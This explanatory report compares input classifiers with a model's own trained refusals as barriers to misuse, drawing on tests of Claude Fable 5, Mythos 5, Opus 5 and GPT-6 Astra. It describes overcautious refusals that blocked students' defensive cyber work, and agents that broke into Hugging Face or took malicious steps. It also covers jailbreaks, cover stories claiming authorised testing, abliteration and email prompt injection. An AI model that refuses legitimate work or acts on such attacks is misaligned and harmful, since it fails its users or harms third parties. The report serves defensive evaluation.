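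In July, people and systems limited the damage without any classifier on the model. A maintainer refused to approve the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Cisco's Nick Biasini draws a similar lesson from the Talos logs. According to Axios, he advises against trusting model guardrails and wants companies to log what agents do on their networks and set up decoy systems to trap hostile agents.

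A tester could measure the classifiers' contribution by repeating the exercise with them on, but smaller effects take more runs to detect. If classifiers cut Mythos 5's rate from 21% to zero, about 40 runs with them and 40 without would probably be enough to detect the drop. If they cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 3% to 1.5%, a tester would need about 1,500 runs of each kind to have a good chance of detecting it. That could be too expensive if each run takes hours.

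Running the classifiers over AISI's existing transcripts would take much less work. It would show which of the 19 actions a classifier would have flagged and whether it would have flagged them before the agent contacted anyone, but not what the agent would have tried after being blocked.

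## Deployments in which the filter is the only barrier

If the primary model complies with nearly every request of some kind, p₂ is close to 1. Almost every such request that gets past the filter then succeeds, so the whole system's failure rate is close to the filter's miss rate. This can happen when an operator serves a model that never learned to refuse, or trains the refusals away. The developer may also want the model to help with a risky subject and leave the dangerous cases to a classifier. Finally, some requests contain nothing that would lead any model to refuse.

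### Models without refusals

Developers make helpful-only models for testing. For example, Anthropic uses one as the automated attacker in its cyber tests because a model with normal refusals might decline to attack. A large developer has little reason to sell a helpful-only model behind a classifier, since it already has the fully trained version.

An input filter is more likely to be the only barrier inside companies that run open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Bianco (2026), writing for Talos in *The safety penalty*, describes GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 as readily available models with far fewer restrictions than the main Western services. People can also remove the safety training from an existing model, a process called abliteration. Bianco advises security teams to keep a fallback for when their usual model refuses, or to use a model that doesn't refuse at all.

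If a team takes the second option and puts a filter in front of the model, that filter is the only barrier. This may be reasonable when only a few trusted analysts use the model. It becomes much riskier if the company later uses the same model for an assistant that is open to all staff and reads mail from outsiders.

### Refusals lost through fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples, such as a company's past launch announcements. This changes the same network that produces the refusals, so it can accidentally weaken them. If every new example shows the model doing what the user asked, the extra training does nothing to reinforce refusing. The company may not notice, because it will mostly test whether the model writes better announcements.

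Accidentally weakening a model's refusals through fine-tuning is probably more common than serving a helpful-only model on purpose, because companies routinely fine-tune models to adapt them. How much of the refusal behaviour remains depends on the model, the training examples and the amount of training. The developer's published refusal rates no longer apply after fine-tuning, so the company has to measure refusal rates on its own version.

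Even a developer's new release can do worse than its predecessor in one area. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 responded appropriately in 54% of test conversations about self-harm, down from 70% for Mythos Preview. The margins of error are wide, and Mythos 5 was a new model, not a fine-tuned copy. Anthropic found the decline by running the same kind of test on both models. A company that fine-tunes a model can likewise compare it with the original by testing both on a few hundred harmful requests.

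### Requests that look ordinary

The filter is the only barrier when it has information that the model lacks or enforces a rule that the model never learned. Planted instructions, hidden purposes and split projects, described in earlier sections, are common problems, but often neither the model nor the filter can recognise them, so nothing stops them.

Two of the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 are probably the only barrier to the requests they block. One screens for distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers to train another model. The other screens for work on building frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them. A distillation request can be an ordinary question, and designing a training system is ordinary engineering. Anthropic objects because the work could speed up developers with weaker safeguards, but that risk usually isn't apparent from the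 request. If these classifiers failed, the model would probably help.

Within a single conversation, a model can sometimes recognise what a series of ordinary requests adds up to. In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user asked Mythos 5 for the parts of an influence campaign one at a time, presenting each as a separate technical question. The model declined the later requests because of what the earlier ones had produced.

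### One model under two names

Hacking is the best documented area in which a developer relies on a classifier. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 is for the general public and has classifiers that block most offensive hacking and some advanced biology. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights with the relevant safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted partners. The 5.1 versions are split the same way.

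Anthropic trains the hacking classifiers to distinguish four categories of request:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts), writing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
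| Benign | Secure coding, patching, log analysis | Allow |

The classifier deliberately blocks some low-risk requests that are probably harmless, including some benign ones, so that fewer dangerous requests get through. Anthropic calls these blocks a "safety margin".

When the classifiers flag a request in Anthropic's apps, the latest Opus model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers it instead of Fable 5, and the app notifies the user. Software that calls Fable 5 directly gets an error that includes the category of the block, unless its developer has opted in to the fallback.

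The gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 gives a rough idea of what the classifiers protect. In one test, a model had to turn known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits, without the browser's other defences in place. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. So a user who gets past Fable 5's classifiers gains access to a model about ten times as likely as Opus 4.8 to complete this kind of exploit.

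Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, has nearly the same blocks. The main difference is that it lets everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, which helps programmers fix their own software. It still blocks looking for them in compiled programs, because attackers often don't have the source code. Security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to have blocks lifted for work such as bug bounties, and companies can do the same for penetration testing.

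### How well the classifiers hold up

Anthropic reports that Opus 5's classifiers catch nearly the same share of harmful requests as Fable 5's, while blocking much less defensive coding. Its automated attacker gets 400 calls to the model per task, is told when a classifier blocks it, and can return to an earlier point and try something else. The attacker's success rate against Opus 5 was very low and similar to its rate against Fable 5. In June, an attacker of this kind completed 5% of tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7 with their default safeguards.

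Outside testers also had little success against Opus 5. Trajectory Labs completed one task in roughly 100 hours, using prompts that Anthropic doesn't expect to work on other tasks. 10a Labs completed none in about 16 hours, and Gray Swan's automated attacker completed none with 150 attempts per task.

The results for Fable 5 suggest that the classifiers do better against known techniques than against new ones. One outside partner tried 30 published jailbreaks and got no harmful answers to single requests. But in a few hours, AISI's testers developed a jailbreak that worked on single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get an agent to take several malicious steps, but they could not reliably get it to complete a whole task. AISI cautions that these were interim results from a short test.

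A classifier can also catch an attack late. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit development, Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. The model had done some work by then.

### What the model refuses without the classifier

Unlike all of those tests, the Firefox trials ran with the classifiers off, and they set an upper limit on how often the models refused outright. Mythos 5 made at least partial progress in 225 of 250 trials, so it can't have refused outright in more than 25 of them, or 10%. By the same reasoning, Opus 5 can't have refused outright in more than 13%.

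Those trials were technical exercises with no stated victim. By contrast, both models refused about 90% of requests in the malicious coding tests described earlier, where the purpose was openly criminal and added safeguards were also off.

The classifier seems to be almost the only barrier to work such as writing exploits, but not to openly criminal requests. A criminal can avoid many of the main model's refusals by describing the work as a security test, which leaves only the classifier to stop the request.

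These figures don't show how often the models would refuse requests in each of the four categories in the table. Mythos 5's overall harmless response rate of 97.09% doesn't help much either, because it averages over 16 policy areas.

### OpenAI's arrangement for Astra

OpenAI also uses classifiers against hacking, but it relies more on the model's own refusals. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests on the model without its production safeguards, so the model would presumably still refuse 91.5% of these requests if the classifiers failed.

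The comparison with Sol probably makes Astra look better than it is, because OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks consists of prompts written to defeat earlier models. OpenAI did draw half the prompts in each fixed set from an automated attacker whose output it had not used in training, to avoid testing Astra only on familiar attacks.

These results can't be compared directly with Anthropic's figures of about 90%, which come from malicious requests without jailbreaks. And 91.5% is still too low to make the classifiers unnecessary, because about one jailbreak in 12 succeeded and a real attacker could try many.

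Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra by default helps with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security flaws, but its safeguards block it from creating exploits. OpenAI first gave the advanced capabilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. With that access, Astra wrote working exploits for flaws that became public after its training data ended, so the model evidently doesn't refuse this work for approved users.

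In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't explain whether Daybreak Blue lifts only the classifiers or also relaxes the model's own refusals. If it does both, someone who steals the password to an approved account gets past both layers.

### Why developers move the work to filters

One reason some deployments rely only on a filter is that developers can update it quickly. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time.

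According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new classifier within 18 days of the order. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms during routine coding. Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor, because less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. That is a fair point about the damage, but the model did the work once the request got past the filter, so its own refusals weren't a second barrier in this case.

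Filters are also usually easier to lift for particular customers than the model's own refusals. Anthropic can give a hospital's security team access to blocked capabilities without training a special model.

The strongest complaint about refusals comes from defenders. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, reports on 2,390 interactions between language models and student teams at a US cyber defence competition. The students were protecting live systems while professional testers attacked them. The models refused 12.2% of the time, and the rate varied widely by task:

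| Defensive task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

Refusals were 2.72 times as likely when a request contained words such as "exploit" or "payload". Saying that the work was authorised also seemed to make refusal more likely. When the researchers removed such statements from refused prompts, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. It isn't clear why the rate for previously refused prompts was only 21.8% to begin with. Perhaps the models answered many of them when asked again.

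Campbell works at Scale, an AI data company, and attributes the refusals to the models' safety training. His summary doesn't identify the models or rule out that filters caused some of the refusals. The students were also under time pressure, and their prompts may have been vaguer than a professional's.

Refusals can also delay the response to a real attack. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff asked their usual cloud model to help investigate, and Bianco reports that it refused. They lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Most companies couldn't have switched so quickly, because running open-weight models isn't their business.

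Relying on filters doesn't stop harmless work from being blocked. When Fable 5 came out, security researchers complained that its classifiers did this. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, who said the model wouldn't even read a blog post loosely related to security. Another researcher found that asking for secure code set off the safeguards. But the developer can correct a filter's mistakes faster, as Anthropic did to some extent with Opus 5, and can exempt people it has vetted.

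### Why keep the refusals

Some deployments have no filter by design. When Anthropic lifts its classifiers for a vetted customer, the model's refusals are the main thing left to stop someone who steals the account or an employee who misuses it. A developer that removed refusals because its filters were good would leave these deployments with no barrier except monitoring.

Refusing openly malicious requests also hinders defenders very little, since few of them need to ask for ransomware to use against a named victim. In its coding tests, Opus 5 refused most malicious requests but completed almost all the legitimate or borderline security tasks. Refusals hinder defenders mostly when the work is ambiguous, and a filter combined with vetting is better suited to those cases because the developer can check who is asking.

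Competent attackers can get past many of these refusals by lying, but some attackers in the Talos cases revealed their intent. The model would also still refuse openly malicious requests if a filter failed for every user at once.

Anthropic and OpenAI both use input filters and train their models to refuse. Anthropic writes that none of Fable 5's safety mechanisms is a perfect defence on its own, and OpenAI strengthened Astra's refusals even though it already had classifiers. The models' behaviour suggests that the two developers rely on each layer to different degrees, but neither has published comparable tests that would show which approach leaves less risk after a filter fails.

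### A test with the filter switched off

An operator can test whether its filter is the only barrier by switching the filter off in a closed copy of the product and attacking that copy. The company in the running example would give its assistant a fake inbox, a fake payroll file, a dummy public account and a disposable server. It should check that the copy can't reach the internet or real systems, because Anthropic's misconfigured tests show what can happen otherwise.

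The company should start by running a fixed set of harmful prompts with the filter in observation-only mode, as OpenAI did in one of its tests of Astra. The filter records what it would have blocked, but every prompt still reaches the model. The company then has results from both the filter and the model for the same prompts, which the joint-failure formula requires.

Fixed prompts don't show how an attacker would adapt, so testers also need to attack the assistant in two rounds, one with the filter blocking normally and one with it off. They should get the same number of attempts in each round and be free to change their approach after every failure. They should try both plausible cover stories and openly malicious requests.

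The measure of success differs for each harm. A leak counts when the fake payroll data reaches an outside address, whatever the assistant tells the employee. Disinformation counts when the text is ready to post, and a malicious action counts when it changes something on the server. Suppose the company makes 200 attempts of each kind and gets the following results, which are invented for illustration:

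| Attempt | Succeeded, filter on | Succeeded, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider's email makes the assistant send out payroll data | 30 (15%) | 32 (16%) |
| An employee gets fifty posts from invented customers | 180 (90%) | 184 (92%) |
| An employee openly asks the assistant to sabotage the launch server | 2 (1%) | 16 (8%) |
| An employee has it break into the server by claiming an authorised test | 20 (10%) | 150 (75%) |

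The filter barely affects the leaks because it reads the employee's prompt, not the outsider's email. The company would do better to restrict where the assistant can send data. Neither layer does much about the fake customers, so someone should approve posts before they go out.

Without the filter, the model still stops 92% of the open sabotage in the last two rows but only 25% of the disguised break-ins. For the break-ins, the filter is the only barrier that stops most of them. Comparing only ratios would hide this difference, since losing the filter makes both kinds of attempt about eight times as likely to succeed. Averaging all four rows would hide it too, giving a success rate of 29% with the filter and 48% without. The assistant doesn't need hacking tools to manage a product launch, so the company can remove them.

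The company should also run ordinary work, including its security staff's requests, through both set-ups to find out how much legitimate work each layer stops. It has to be careful with small samples, because even if none of 200 attempts succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

A company that buys access to a closed model can usually switch off its own filter but not the developer's classifiers. Its "filter off" results therefore still include the developer's protection and understate what would get through without it. With Fable 5, testers who call the model directly can at least tell classifier blocks from the model's own refusals, because the error for a classifier block includes a category. If the automatic fallback is on, they may mistake an answer from an Opus model for one from Fable 5.

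The company needs to repeat the test whenever it fine-tunes or replaces the model. Either change can weaken the model's refusals without affecting how many prompts the filter blocks, so the company would not detect the problem from the filter's statistics.
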